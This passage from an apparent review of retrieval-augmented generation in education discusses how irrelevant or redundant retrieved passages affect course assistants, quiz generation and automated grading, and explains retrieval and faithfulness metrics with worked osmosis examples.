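A student who asks why water moves in osmosis needs an explanation, which a bare definition doesn't provide even if it closely matches the question. In *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026) tested whether similarity search finds the kind of passage a teacher would use. Their course, taught in French, covers the design of databases that help organisations make decisions.

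The instructor had divided the course website into labelled passages of nine types, including definitions, explanations, illustrations and comparisons. Over three weeks, 24 students sent the assistant 195 questions. The instructor labelled each question with the concepts involved and what the student wanted, which determined the type of passage a good answer needed. Brisson and colleagues then ran an ordinary similarity search on each question and checked whether the first 15 results included a passage of that type on the right concept.

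| What the student wanted | Cases | Needed passage in the first 15 results |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | 55 | 89.1% |
| An explanation | 91 | 58.2% |
| A comparison | 21 | 14.3% |
| All requests | 188 | 62.6% |

(The total includes other requests, such as for examples, that were too rare to give reliable figures.)

Allowing fifteen passages is generous, because Beacon keeps only seven. The search did well on definitions, perhaps because a question that names a concept resembles the sentence that defines it. Brisson and colleagues argue that it did badly on comparisons because the needed passage describes a relationship between two concepts, which the question's vector does not capture. Students seldom asked for comparisons, but they most often asked for explanations. The search did even worse on 96 questions that the instructor had written to cover every type of request, finding the needed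 passage in 42.1% of cases overall and 7.5% of comparisons.

These figures describe only the search. Brisson and colleagues did not assess the answers. A capable model could probably write a decent explanation from a definition and an example, but it would have to add reasoning from its training, which would make the answer less faithful to the course. The failure is also hard to notice because all 15 passages may be accurate and on topic.

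The assistant addresses this by first identifying what the student wants and then selecting passages by their labels, but the identification step can also fail. A simple rule-based program made no decision on 133 of the 195 questions, although 37 of those were social messages or outside the course. When it did decide, 73% of its pairings of a request with a concept were right. Gemini 2.0 Flash made a decision on about 95% of the questions, but only 60% of its pairings were right. A wrong pairing gives the generator the wrong type of passage, or a passage on the wrong concept, and the student gets no warning.

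### Staying close to the textbook

Even when course material is the standard, making the assistant follow it as closely as possible may not be best, a study by Henkel, Levonian and colleagues suggests. *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, the 2024 conference version of the study, which first appeared in 2023, used 51 questions that students had posted on a mathematics forum, such as how to multiply fractions. For each question, the system retrieved one section of a prealgebra textbook, and GPT-3.5 wrote three answers, each from a different prompt. The first prompt did not include the section, the second invited the model to use it only if it was relevant, and the third told the model to refer to it.

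Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers. They preferred answers written with the optional instruction to those written with the firm one in 63.8% of comparisons, and to those written without the textbook section in 57.5%. They also rated how well the section supported each answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages were 0.52 without the section, 0.59 with the optional instruction and 0.90 with the firm one. The educators therefore did not prefer the answers that followed the textbook most closely.

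The search often found the wrong section, which may explain this result, but the ratings do not confirm it. The researchers judged 70.6% of the sections to be at least on topic, but only 33.3% to be at least partly relevant to the question, so under the firm instruction the model often had to refer to a section of little use. Answers were better grounded when the section was more relevant, but relevance was not significantly related to which answers people preferred. The raters also disagreed a good deal, and 51 questions may be too few to detect the effect. Another possibility is that textbook explanations do not suit a short reply to a 13-year-old.

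Answers that GPT-3.5 wrote without the section in its prompt still scored 0.52. Raters found some of the section's content in these answers, presumably because both covered standard school mathematics. Agreement between an answer and a passage therefore does not prove that the model used the passage.

A follow-up paper, *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning* (Levonian, Henkel and colleagues, 2025), includes data from more than 8,000 student conversations on Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor used mainly in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. The conversations were about growth mindset, the belief that ability improves with practice. They provide no evidence about retrieval because the chatbot did not retrieve any passages for them. The paper's evidence on retrieval still comes from the 51 questions and nine raters, none of whom were students.

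### How much could better retrieval fix?

Liu and colleagues listed 29 kinds of failure and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check each of the 900 conversations in *EduWild* for them. On 45 conversations that two people also labelled, the model's judgements agreed closely with theirs. The most common failures appear below, followed by the one most directly connected with course documents.

| Failure | Share of conversations |
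|---|---|
| Skipped a step that the teacher's instructions required | 53.8% |
| Did not explain what the chatbot could do | 33.4% |
| Gave too much content at once | 27.1% |
| Asked several questions at once, most of which went unanswered | 21.1% |
| Did something that the teacher had forbidden | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Ignored or misread the course material (code F4, "grounding failure") | 10% or less |

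The most frequent errors are not necessarily the most harmful. A skipped step might be a closing summary, while a single false statement about a medical procedure could matter a great deal in a nursing course. Five chatbots also produced more than half of the conversations, so a different mix of courses could change the percentages considerably.

Liu and colleagues did not link individual errors to what a search returned, although 32 of the 35 chatbots had at least one file attached, such as a syllabus or a textbook. Incorrect content may have come from a distracting passage, a missing passage, an arithmetic error or the model's training. The 10.1% is therefore the most that retrieval noise could account for in that category, and its actual share is unknown.

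Eliminating all incorrect content and grounding failures through better retrieval would improve at most about 20% of the conversations, and fewer if the two often occurred together. Better retrieval might also make some incomplete answers complete. It would do little directly to prevent skipped steps, because those steps are in the teacher's instructions, not the documents. Irrelevant passages could conceivably make a model less likely to follow its instructions, but the study did not test that.

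Liu and colleagues then ran an experiment that reduced factual errors without improving retrieval. They recruited 200 college students to play learners with ten of the chatbots. Half used the original versions, and half used versions with added instructions, including to admit uncertainty and keep answers manageable. According to the paper's appendix, the chatbots received only the names of the attached files, not their contents. The share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%, and the share with too much content fell from 39.7% to 7.6%. Some of the improvement may have come from answers containing less. Skipped steps fell only from 43.9% to 32.2%, and full solutions given too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

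Of the systems covered here, only CourseChat's developers separated search failures from writing failures. They checked answers to ten selected textbook questions. Three answers were supported, two contradicted their sources and one was only partly supported. In the other four cases, the search missed available evidence. Every citation led to a real source. Better search might have fixed those four cases, while the three contradictory or partly supported answers suggest a problem in how the generator used its passages. Ten hand-picked questions cannot establish general rates for either kind of failure.

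In the twelve-case test with passages fixed in advance, CourseChat's regular model (an 8-billion-parameter Llama) still made incorrect claims about accounting and attributed an equation to an exercise that did not contain it. The larger Qwen model corrected some of these mistakes but made others, including the guarantee about cash.

Improving search could still bring large gains where students' wording was the obstacle. In five of the courses, the developers changed how the system worked out the topic of a follow-up question, without changing the generator. It then identified the intended topic for between 90% and 100% of follow-ups, up from between 23% and 40%. After that change, 66 requests on 24 topics still returned no usable passage. The developers searched for those topics again in cleaner wording and found evidence on 19. The other five topics need work on the course documents or the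 index.

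## Errors in quizzes and exam questions

Every student who understood the topic loses marks when an answer key is wrong, whereas a wrong answer from a course assistant misleads only the student who asked. A question also has several parts, and retrieved passages can cause errors in any of them.

### What a valid question needs

A multiple-choice question has a stem (the question itself), a key (the right answer) and several wrong options. Tian, Huynh and colleagues (2026) say in *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* that the stem must make the task clear and the source material must support only one answer. They add that the wrong options must be plausible, similar in form to the key and different from one another. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, An (2026) cites older guidance for human test writers that a question should also not give away the answer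 and should test what it is meant to test. In a school quiz, that has to be something the class has learned.

The five osmosis passages could break all of these requirements.

| Requirement | Faulty output | How the passage causes it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear stem | "According to the definition above, which way does water move?" | The generator copies a reference from A that students cannot follow |
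| One right answer | A "wrong" option says that water molecules spread from where there are more of them to where there are fewer | C describes diffusion in these terms, and they also fit osmosis |
| A correct key | "From the concentrated side to the dilute side" | E describes reverse osmosis |
| Plausible wrong options | "A pump cleans sea water" | E supplies an option that nobody would choose |
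| Content that was taught | "Which equation gives the osmotic pressure of a dilute solution?" | D is a university text |

The second fault is probably the hardest to notice. Many textbooks introduce osmosis as the diffusion of water, so a student who picks the diffusion option can reasonably argue for a mark. A teacher who checks only that the answer key is correct will miss this problem, but would notice the osmotic pressure equation at once.

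Redundant passages can cause a fault that appears only when the teacher reads the whole quiz. If the generator writes one question from the textbook's definition and another from a slide that repeats it, the quiz tests the same fact twice, even though each question may be good on its own.

Few experiments isolate the effects of irrelevant or redundant passages. Among the studies of quizzes and marking covered here, only one, on essay grading, deliberately added irrelevant text. Others varied the number of passages or examples, or switched parts of a system on and off. The rest compared whole systems, so they can show which system produces better questions but not whether irrelevant passages caused the difference.

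### "Based on Example 5(d) in the notes"

*Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* (Abdul Wahid, Nadim and colleagues, 2025) compared four whole systems. In each, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions in Malay about rational numbers for the first year of secondary school. Two systems used only a prompt. The other two also searched 84 pages of teachers' notes, one with standard software and one with custom code that kept each worked example in a single passage.

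Software then compared the questions with the official teaching plan, a one-page list of learning goals, in two ways. It measured the cosine similarity between each question and the closest goal. A second RAG system also tried to answer each question from the plan, and the question counted as valid if the system found relevant text and gave a plausible answer.

| Version | Similarity to the plan | Counted as valid |
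|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 0.58 | 15% |
| Basic prompt | 0.55 | 12% |
| Standard retrieval | 0.86 | 92% |
| Retrieval with custom passages | 0.89 | 96% |

The gap between the versions with and without retrieval is very large, but it is weak evidence of whether the questions would work in class. The validity test used only the stem, so it could not detect a wrong answer key or a second right answer. It also seems to have rejected many reasonable questions. The published sample questions from the two prompt-only versions cover the definition of an integer and the value of 5 + (−3), and the plan's goals include both describing and adding integers.

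The published sample question from standard retrieval begins "Based on Example 5(d) in the notes" and asks for the value of −1 − (−4). Students don't have the notes in an exam, and anyone who does have them can copy the answer. Students without the notes can still answer the question because it includes the calculation, and a teacher could delete the opening phrase. The sample from the custom version has the same fault, since it refers to "Example 7(a)".

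Abdul Wahid and colleagues present these references as evidence that the questions rest on the source, and the references do show that the generator used the notes. But the text that ties a question to its source can also make the question unsuitable for a test. Here the retrieved passage was relevant, but the generator copied a part it should have left out of the question.

While generating practice questions for the SAT, a US college admissions test, An dealt with a related problem. Textbook passages often contain phrases such as "as shown above", and if the software cuts the passage in the wrong place, it leaves out what was shown and the generator may invent it. To prevent this, An kept enough surrounding text in each passage for such references to make sense. This helps the generator interpret the passage, but the phrase can still end up in a question.

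### When experts rate the questions

Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) also compared whole systems in *Harnessing Structured Knowledge*, but used human judges. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 250 high-school physics questions with each of three methods. The first used no course material. The second retrieved the three textbook passages most similar to the topic. The third used a concept map, a database in which the team had recorded each topic's formulas, prerequisites and common misconceptions. Two physics experts rated every question, and a question passed a criterion only if both approved.

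| Criterion | No retrieval | Textbook passages | Concept map |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 98.8% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| Question and key correct | 75.6% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Different from others on the topic | 54.8% | 50.0% | 87.6% |
| Plausible wrong options | 60.8% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| Passed every criterion | 37.6% | 37.2% | 75.2% |

Retrieving textbook passages made almost no difference to the share of fully acceptable questions. Questions written with retrieved passages had slightly better keys and wrong options, but more of them were off-topic (13 out of 250, compared with 3) and they were slightly more repetitive. Scaria and colleagues report that the search sometimes returned tangential or irrelevant text. This could explain the off-topic questions, but they did not test it by comparing questions written from good and bad search results.

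The concept map method did much better, but it also showed the generator its earlier questions, told it not to repeat them, and had the model check each question and answer key and try again if they failed. The other two methods did none of this. The record of earlier questions probably explains much of the improvement in variety.

The team also gave 145 students in India a selection of the questions whose keys both experts had approved. Students said when they were guessing. Their guesses were right 37.1% of the time on questions written without retrieval, 33.2% with textbook passages and 28.1% with the concept map. The result for textbook passages did not differ significantly from either of the others. One likely reason for the concept map's lower figure is that its wrong options were harder to rule out.

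These results look much less favourable to retrieval than the Malaysian ones. The model may have needed less help with standard physics in English than with a particular Malay syllabus. The measures also differ, since a question can closely resemble a learning goal and still have the wrong answer in its key, which the physics experts would have caught.

### Off-topic, repeated and ambiguous questions

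*KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the causes because it adds the parts of a system in stages. GPT-4o-mini wrote questions on history, biology and mathematics at two levels of difficulty. Some versions of the system received passages from Wikipedia. Some also received a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two things, and wrote questions by following chains of these links. Some used a filter, in which a model checked each question against five criteria and discarded it if it failed any of them.

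Subject experts checked 100 questions for each version, subject and level, without knowing which version had produced each question. These are the average numbers of faults per 100 questions.

| Fault | Model alone | Passages | Passages and graph | Passages and filter | Passages, graph and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 7.2 | 4.7 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Repeated | 15.2 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
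| Not exactly one right answer | 13.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Overlapping options | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Key not supported by the evidence | 23.0 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

(The last row is not a fair comparison for the model alone, because that version had no evidence to support its keys.)

Adding passages more than halved the number of questions that had no right answer or more than one. Adding the graph raised the number of off-topic questions from about 5 to 26, and to 36 at the harder level, where the chains of facts are longer. A chain that starts at osmosis could lead to reverse osmosis, then to desalination, then to the water supply of a particular city. A question about that city's water supply would not belong in a quiz on osmosis, even though every link in the chain is true.

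This is the clearest sign in these studies that loosely related material can lead to off-topic questions. It is not quite a test of retrieval noise, because the system instructed the generator to write from the chain, whereas a generator that receives a distracting passage among better ones can ignore it. So the figure of 26 in 100 does not estimate how often a passage like E would lead to an off-topic question.

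The graph also seems to have improved the wrong options. Amanlou and colleagues tested how easy the questions were by giving them to a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. It answered about 99% correctly when the generator had used passages alone, and about 80% when the generator had also used the graph. Faulty questions could also lower the score, but it was still only 78% in the full version, which had far fewer faults. Related facts can supply plausible wrong options, as Passage C could supply one about diffusion, so removing all related material from the prompt might make a quiz too easy.

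A model asked for many questions on one topic repeats itself even without retrieved passages. The model repeated itself about as often without passages (15.2 per 100) as with them (14.0), and in the physics study nearly half of the questions written without retrieval failed the test for variety. Redundant passages may add to the problem, but removing Passage B would not guarantee five different questions. Both studies reduced repetition by checking the questions, either with a filter or with a record of earlier ones.

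### Removing one step at a time

TeachMateGPT, the Bangladeshi system that writes science questions from a Class 8 textbook, has a step that finds heavily overlapping retrieved passages and keeps only the most informative. Another step adds text from the surrounding lesson when a retrieved passage is only a fragment. Faria and colleagues removed each of these steps in turn. A language model scored the questions from 0 to 1, and three teachers rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had produced them.

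| Version | Faithfulness | Relevance to the request | Teachers: fit with curriculum | Teachers: overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.96 | 0.89 | 4.90 | 4.80 |
| Without the redundancy step | 0.83 | 0.81 | 3.80 | 3.95 |
| Without the context step | 0.84 | 0.82 | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| Without the final check | 0.79 | 0.86 | 3.25 | 3.55 |
| Simple RAG | 0.68 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

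Removing the redundancy step lowered faithfulness by 0.13 and the teachers' usefulness rating by 0.85. If these results are taken at face value, repeated passages make quiz questions substantially worse.

Another part of the paper makes that reading doubtful. Faria and colleagues also ran 16 science requests to see how often the system withheld a question because its evidence was too thin. The full system withheld 2, and the versions without the redundancy step or the context step withheld 3 each. In an appendix, they explain that these two versions behaved almost identically because none of the 16 requests produced near-duplicate passages or a fragment with missing context. Yet in a note beside the results, they attribute the weaker performance without the redundancy step to duplicates. If there were no duplicates, the extra refusal must have had another cause, and a difference of one request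 in 16 could easily be chance.

The quality scores may come from other requests that did produce duplicates. Without a count of the duplicates in those prompts, nobody can tell how much of the 0.13 is due to repetition. The result for the final check also calls for caution. According to the paper, this check scores finished questions for the teacher without changing them, yet removing it lowered the rating for fit with the curriculum from 4.90 to 3.25, the largest drop of any single removal. Either the full system's ratings came from a better selection of questions, or something else differed between the versions.

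### What BengaliMCQ's 91% measures

*BengaliMCQ* (Surzo, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system cut the average length of the text in the prompt from 43,591 tokens to 1,651 and raised accuracy to 91.41%. Accuracy here is the share of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from past public exams that the system answered correctly, not the share of generated questions that were correct.

The system uses the same retrieved passages to write new questions and to answer existing ones. The passages come from four Bengali secondary-school textbooks, two on literature and one each on biology and social studies. The system chooses them using a graph of each book that links chapters, headings, passages and sentences. Every version used Gemini 3.1 for both tasks.

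| Version | Average text in the prompt | Exam questions answered correctly | Generated questions: similarity to topic | Generated questions: writing flaws (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text, plain request | 43,591 tokens | 57.2% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Long text, with examples | 43,591 tokens | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Long text, step-by-step reasoning | 43,591 tokens | 71.9% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
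| Ordinary search and reranking | 2,825 tokens | 82.8% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Graph search and reranking | 1,651 tokens | 91.4% | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The gain is almost 20 points over the best long prompt and 8.6 points over ordinary search, which is the fairer comparison for anyone choosing a retriever. This fits the idea that surplus text may make answers harder to find, but length was not the only difference. Prompting the model differently with the same long text changed accuracy by almost 15 points.

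The advantage over ordinary search is also larger than expected from the difference in retrieval. In a separate test, graph search put 88.6% of the needed passages in its top five, compared with 87.1% for ordinary search with a reranker. The shorter prompt may explain part of the remaining difference, but the study did not vary prompt length while keeping the useful passages the same.

The evidence is weaker for generated questions. The short prompts produced questions closer to the requested topic, as measured by cosine similarity, but the long prompt with step-by-step reasoning produced slightly fewer writing flaws, as judged by GPT-5.2 (0.22 compared with 0.24). Surzo and colleagues also had two experts rate 140 questions from the graph version, and 82% received at least 3 out of 4 for relevance to the topic. The experts did not rate questions from the other versions or judge whether the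 answer keys were correct.

### Marking with retrieved guidelines and examples

Systems that mark students' work can also retrieve passages, such as scoring guidelines, course notes or answers a teacher has already graded. A poor passage can change a student's mark.

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval-augmented grading on about 120 short explanations that students at two US middle schools wrote for three science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer on three aspects: scientific content, scientific reasoning, and use of ideas that apply across the sciences. When the model was given four retrieved passages of guidance, its agreement with the experts' scores rose by 3 to 22 percentage points across all nine combinations of question and aspect.

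The largest gain is misleading. On one aspect of the first question, agreement rose from 73.9% to 95.7%, but almost every student had received the same score from the experts. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The paper reports a kappa of 0.000 for this combination, down from 0.074 without retrieval. A grader that gave every answer the most common score would also have a kappa of 0, because it would agree with the experts 95.7% of the time, the same rate expected by chance. The retrieved guidance apparently led the model to give every answer the same score.

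Chu and colleagues then varied the number of retrieved passages. More passages generally helped on the first question, but accuracy on the second typically peaked at two or three passages and then fell. The best number also depended on how many graded examples were in the prompt. It was usually four passages with no examples, but one with three examples and two with six. This suggests that guidance and examples partly duplicate each other, so extra passages help less. The experiment changed the amount of text and not its relevance directly, although lower-ranked passages tend to be less relevant. The second question had only 31 answers, so a single answer changed accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

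*From Flat to Structural* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, compared whole systems for grading answers to six science tasks. Averaged over the three aspects, accuracy was 34% without retrieval, 35% with ordinary retrieval, and 64% and 69% with two methods that search a graph of linked concepts. The researchers attribute the difference more to missing evidence than to irrelevant passages. If a student writes that high heat stops a reaction, ordinary retrieval finds text on temperature and on reaction rates, but it may miss the passage on denaturation, in which heat changes an enzyme's shape so that it no longer works. The grader then cannot confirm the link between heat and the stopped reaction from its passages. This explanation is reasonable, but the systems also differed in how much text they gave the grader and how they organised it. *TrueGradeAI*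 (2025), which also compared whole systems, reports that retrieval from teachers' materials brought marks closer to those of human graders.

Graded examples carry a risk that guidelines do not, because an example essay may resemble the student's in topic and wording but differ greatly in quality. *TeachGrade* (2026) describes a system that looks for examples only among answers judged about equally complete, because two answers on one topic can reflect very different reasoning.

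Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, used Llama 3.3 70B to grade school-leaving exams in German and retrieved graded texts similar to each student's. In one set-up, the model first graded the retrieved texts and received the correct grade after each attempt. Very good or very bad examples then often skewed its later grades towards the most recent grades. A fixed set of one excellent, one average and one failed text gave steadier results.

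Retrieving additional similar texts did not help either. With one retrieved text, the model matched the human's final grade in 30.8% of exams, compared with 27.9% with four and 28.3% with seven. A version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily fell from 0.48 with one text to 0.47 with four and 0.38 with seven. The percentages fit totals of 78, 86 and 99 exams, so the three conditions may not have covered the same students. Each condition was also run only once, and only one person had graded each exam.

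Kubesch and colleagues ran the only deliberate test of irrelevant text in marking. Cuconasu and colleagues had found that random passages could raise accuracy, so Kubesch and colleagues added texts made of random words to the prompt. They saw no improvement but give no figures, so the test does not show whether the random words changed any marks. Random words are also much easier to recognise as irrelevant than a well-written essay on another task.

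Irrelevant text can enter a grading prompt even when nothing is retrieved. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) examined how leaving earlier conversation in the prompt affects a model's marking of work from software engineering courses. The paper suggests that this history may divert the model from the student's submission, but it found no simple relation between the history and the marks. As a precaution, schools could start a new conversation for each student, which takes almost no effort.

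### Lesson plans and reading texts

None of these studies tested lesson plans or reading texts. The closest evidence is still Qing and colleagues' experiment with plans and summaries.

A lesson plan has no answer key, so problems may be harder to recognise than in a quiz. From the five osmosis passages, a generator might write ten minutes on water treatment and an activity that needs the osmotic pressure equation. Every sentence could be true and match a retrieved passage, so a faithfulness check would find no errors. The teacher would have to notice that the activity is too hard and that the lesson has no time left for plant cells. Water treatment might even be a good addition if the class already understands osmosis, but the retriever cannot take this into account when the request gives only the topic and the students' age.

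## Measuring noise and the errors it causes

A faithfulness check compares the generated text only with the retrieved passages. Developers can also score the passages before the generator writes anything, or compare the finished text with an accepted answer or a teacher's opinion. Each measure misses some kinds of noise, so a high score on one is weak evidence that the material suits a class.

### Scoring the passages

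Suppose the retriever returns the five osmosis passages in the order E (reverse osmosis), A (the textbook definition), C (diffusion), B (the slide that repeats the definition) and D (the university text). A teacher has marked A and B as containing what the task needs, and the collection holds no other such passages.

The simplest scores count the marked passages:

precision at k = marked passages in the top k / passages retrieved

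recall at k = marked passages in the top k / all marked passages in the collection

Here precision at 5 is 2/5 = 0.4 and recall at 5 is 2/2 = 1. Precision is the more direct measure of noise, but its maximum is often low. Many of the questions in *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* need only one passage from a syllabus, so their precision at 10 cannot exceed 0.1.

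Recall doesn't measure noise, and in a small collection it can be high by chance. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a university chatbot that answers questions about the rules for postponing exams. The chatbot retrieves six passages for every question from a collection of only ten. Those six included a needed passage for 89% of the answerable questions, but six passages picked at random would have done so for 73%.

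NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes the order into account, giving less credit to passages further down:

DCG = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

In this formula, relᵢ is the relevance label of the passage at rank i, and the label is 1 for A and B and 0 for the others. With A second and B fourth, DCG is 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂5 = 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. The best order would put A and B in the first two ranks, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG is 1.06 / 1.63 = 0.65.

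Context precision also rewards a good order. It belongs to RAGAS, a widely used set of scores that a language model calculates. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, give this formula:

context precision = Σ vₖPₖ / Σ vₖ

Here vₖ is 1 if the passage at rank k is useful and 0 otherwise, and Pₖ is the precision of the first k passages. Precision is 1/2 at A and 2/4 at B, so context precision is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5.

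| Results, in order | Precision at 5 | Recall at 5 | NDCG at 5 | Context precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, A, C, B, D | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The first two rows contain the same noise, but the second has perfect NDCG and context precision. Rehman and colleagues point out that passages below the last useful one have no effect on context precision. In the third row, nothing needed for the definition is missing, but recall and NDCG are low because both metrics count the redundant slide as a separate success.

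Two other scores do count the noise. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "context precision" for the share of retrieved passages that are useful, which is 0.4 in the first two rows. Because the name has more than one meaning, figures from different papers may not be comparable. In *Ragas*, the paper that introduced RAGAS, Es, James and colleagues (2023) divided the number of sentences needed for the answer by the number retrieved. If the task needs 3 of the 50 sentences in the five passages, the score is 0.06. They found this the hardest of their three scores to automate, because ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences in long passages.

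All of these scores depend on who marks the passages. A biologist might mark D as relevant, which would raise precision at 5 to 0.6 even though D makes the material less suitable for 13-year-olds. If the class's teacher marks the passages with the class in mind, the score from the same formula also reflects whether they suit the students' level.

None of these scores suits a request with several parts, such as a revision page. For such requests, Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, introduced a framework called CRUX, which splits each request into sub-questions:

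coverage = sub-questions that at least one passage answers / all sub-questions

Suppose the page should explain what osmosis is, which way the water moves, what the membrane does and what happens to a plant cell in salt water. If A answers the first three and no passage mentions plant cells, coverage is 3/4 = 0.75 in every row of the table. The slide rightly earns nothing extra, but C, D and E cost nothing either. Ju and colleagues therefore add a density score, which compares coverage per token with that of an ideal set of passages:

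density = √[(coverage / tokens) ÷ (ideal coverage / ideal tokens)]

If every passage has 200 tokens and the ideal set is A plus one passage on plant cells, the five passages score √[(0.75 / 1,000) ÷ (1 / 400)] = 0.55. A alone scores 1.22, higher than the ideal set's 1, even though it omits plant cells, so density makes sense only alongside coverage.

### Do better retrieval scores mean better answers?

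Ju and colleagues tested their scores on 150 requests for reports based on news articles. A language model wrote the sub-questions from human-written summaries and rated how well each passage answered them. The team then drew 48 sets of ten passages at random from search results, had a small Llama model write a text from each set, and compared the passages' scores with the coverage of the finished text. The rank correlation with the text's coverage was 0.68 for the passages' coverage score, 0.58 for recall and 0.56 for NDCG.

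Samuel and colleagues found that coverage predicts complete reports better than relevance does, but this may depend on how many passages the system retrieves. When they compared real retrieval methods with ten passages each, coverage did slightly worse than NDCG on both sets of requests (0.59 against 0.64, and 0.71 against 0.73). It did better only when the number of passages matched the number in the ideal set.

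Song, Zhou and colleagues reported a more serious mismatch in *Less is More for RAG* (January 2026). They took 2,724 questions from Natural Questions, retrieved five passages for each by keyword search, and had Qwen2.5-7B answer from either one passage or up to five. They compared seven ways of ordering or selecting the passages, keeping the model, instructions and candidate passages the same. Two were versions of their own method, which discards passages that do not make the model sufficiently more certain of its answer. They scored answers with F1, the measure of shared words used in the mathematics textbook study.

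| Method | NDCG, one passage | F1, one passage | NDCG, up to five | F1, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Reranker with the highest NDCG | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Mild pruning | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
| Strict pruning | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

Strict pruning had the lowest NDCG of the seven methods but produced the best answers. Across the seven, the rank correlation between NDCG and F1 is about 0.1 with one passage and −0.5 with up to five. Song and colleagues' explanation is that several passages on the right topic may repeat one another, add conditions or disagree slightly. The model then spreads its probability over more possible answers and is less likely to produce the right one.

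The explanation is plausible, but the correlations depend heavily on the two pruning methods. Without them, the correlation with one passage is 0.9, so NDCG was a good guide to which single passage to use. With five passages, the other five methods gave the generator the same passages in different orders, and their F1 scores differed by only about 0.003. Pruning also tends to lower NDCG automatically, as the third row of the osmosis table shows.

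Some of the gain from pruning may have come from using no passages. With a limit of one passage, strict pruning cut the average prompt on these questions from 216 tokens to 104, which suggests that most prompts contained only the question and instructions. Pandey's small models also did better without retrieved passages. NDCG was very low for every method, so the labelled passages were seldom near the top of the results. The pruning study gives a good reason not to use NDCG to decide how many passages to include, but a weaker reason to ignore it when choosing between retrievers.

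### Comparing the output with its passages

RAGAS measures faithfulness in two steps. A language model breaks the output into short statements, then checks each one against the retrieved passages:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

Suppose a student asks which way water moves in osmosis, and the generator uses passage E to reply that in reverse osmosis a pump pushes water through a membrane, the water moves to the dilute side, and the salt stays behind. The passage supports all three statements, so faithfulness is 3/3 = 1. The statements are also true, but they don't help the student, who asked about a different process.

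Answer relevancy is meant to catch replies that miss the question. A language model reads the reply and writes several questions that it would answer. The score is their average cosine similarity to the real question:

answer relevancy = (1/n) Σ cos(real question, generated questionᵢ)

If three generated questions have similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, the score is 0.93. This measure may give the reply about reverse osmosis a lower score, though perhaps not by much, since descriptions of the two processes share so many words. It cannot detect a reply that gives the wrong direction for osmosis, because the model would write a question about which way the water moves whether the reply said "water moves to the dilute side" or "water moves to the concentrated side".

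These scores also handle refusals poorly. Rehman and colleagues note that RAGAS gives "I don't know" an answer relevancy of zero, and a refusal contains no statements to check for faithfulness. The Spanish assistant that answered a question about OpenShift from text about Kubernetes probably scored higher on relevancy than it would have if it had correctly declined to answer.

The advising study gave a 7-billion-parameter Japanese model increasing numbers of syllabus passages. Faithfulness stayed fairly steady up to ten passages and then fell, while answer relevancy hardly changed. The researchers attribute the fall to unnecessary passages, which the small model handled poorly. Its replies contained more unsupported statements but stayed on the subject of the question, which is all that answer relevancy measures.

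Adding passages cannot remove support that a statement already had, so the replies must have changed, unless the checking model overlooked evidence in the longer text. Ru and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they increased the number of passages from 5 to 20. Faithfulness rose from 88.1% to 92.2%, probably because the extra passages contained more of the needed facts. The effect therefore depends on the generator and on what the extra passages contain.

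Ru and colleagues' RAGChecker comes closer to measuring the damage from noise. It compares each statement in the output with a reference answer as well as with the passages:

noise sensitivity = incorrect statements that a retrieved passage supports / all statements

It reports the score separately for "relevant" passages, which contain at least one fact from the reference answer, and "irrelevant" ones, which contain none. Suppose an explanation of osmosis has five statements, three of which match the reference. The fourth, that a pump drives the water, comes from E. The fifth, that roots take in water by osmosis, comes from A. If E is irrelevant, noise sensitivity is 1/5 = 20% for each type of passage.

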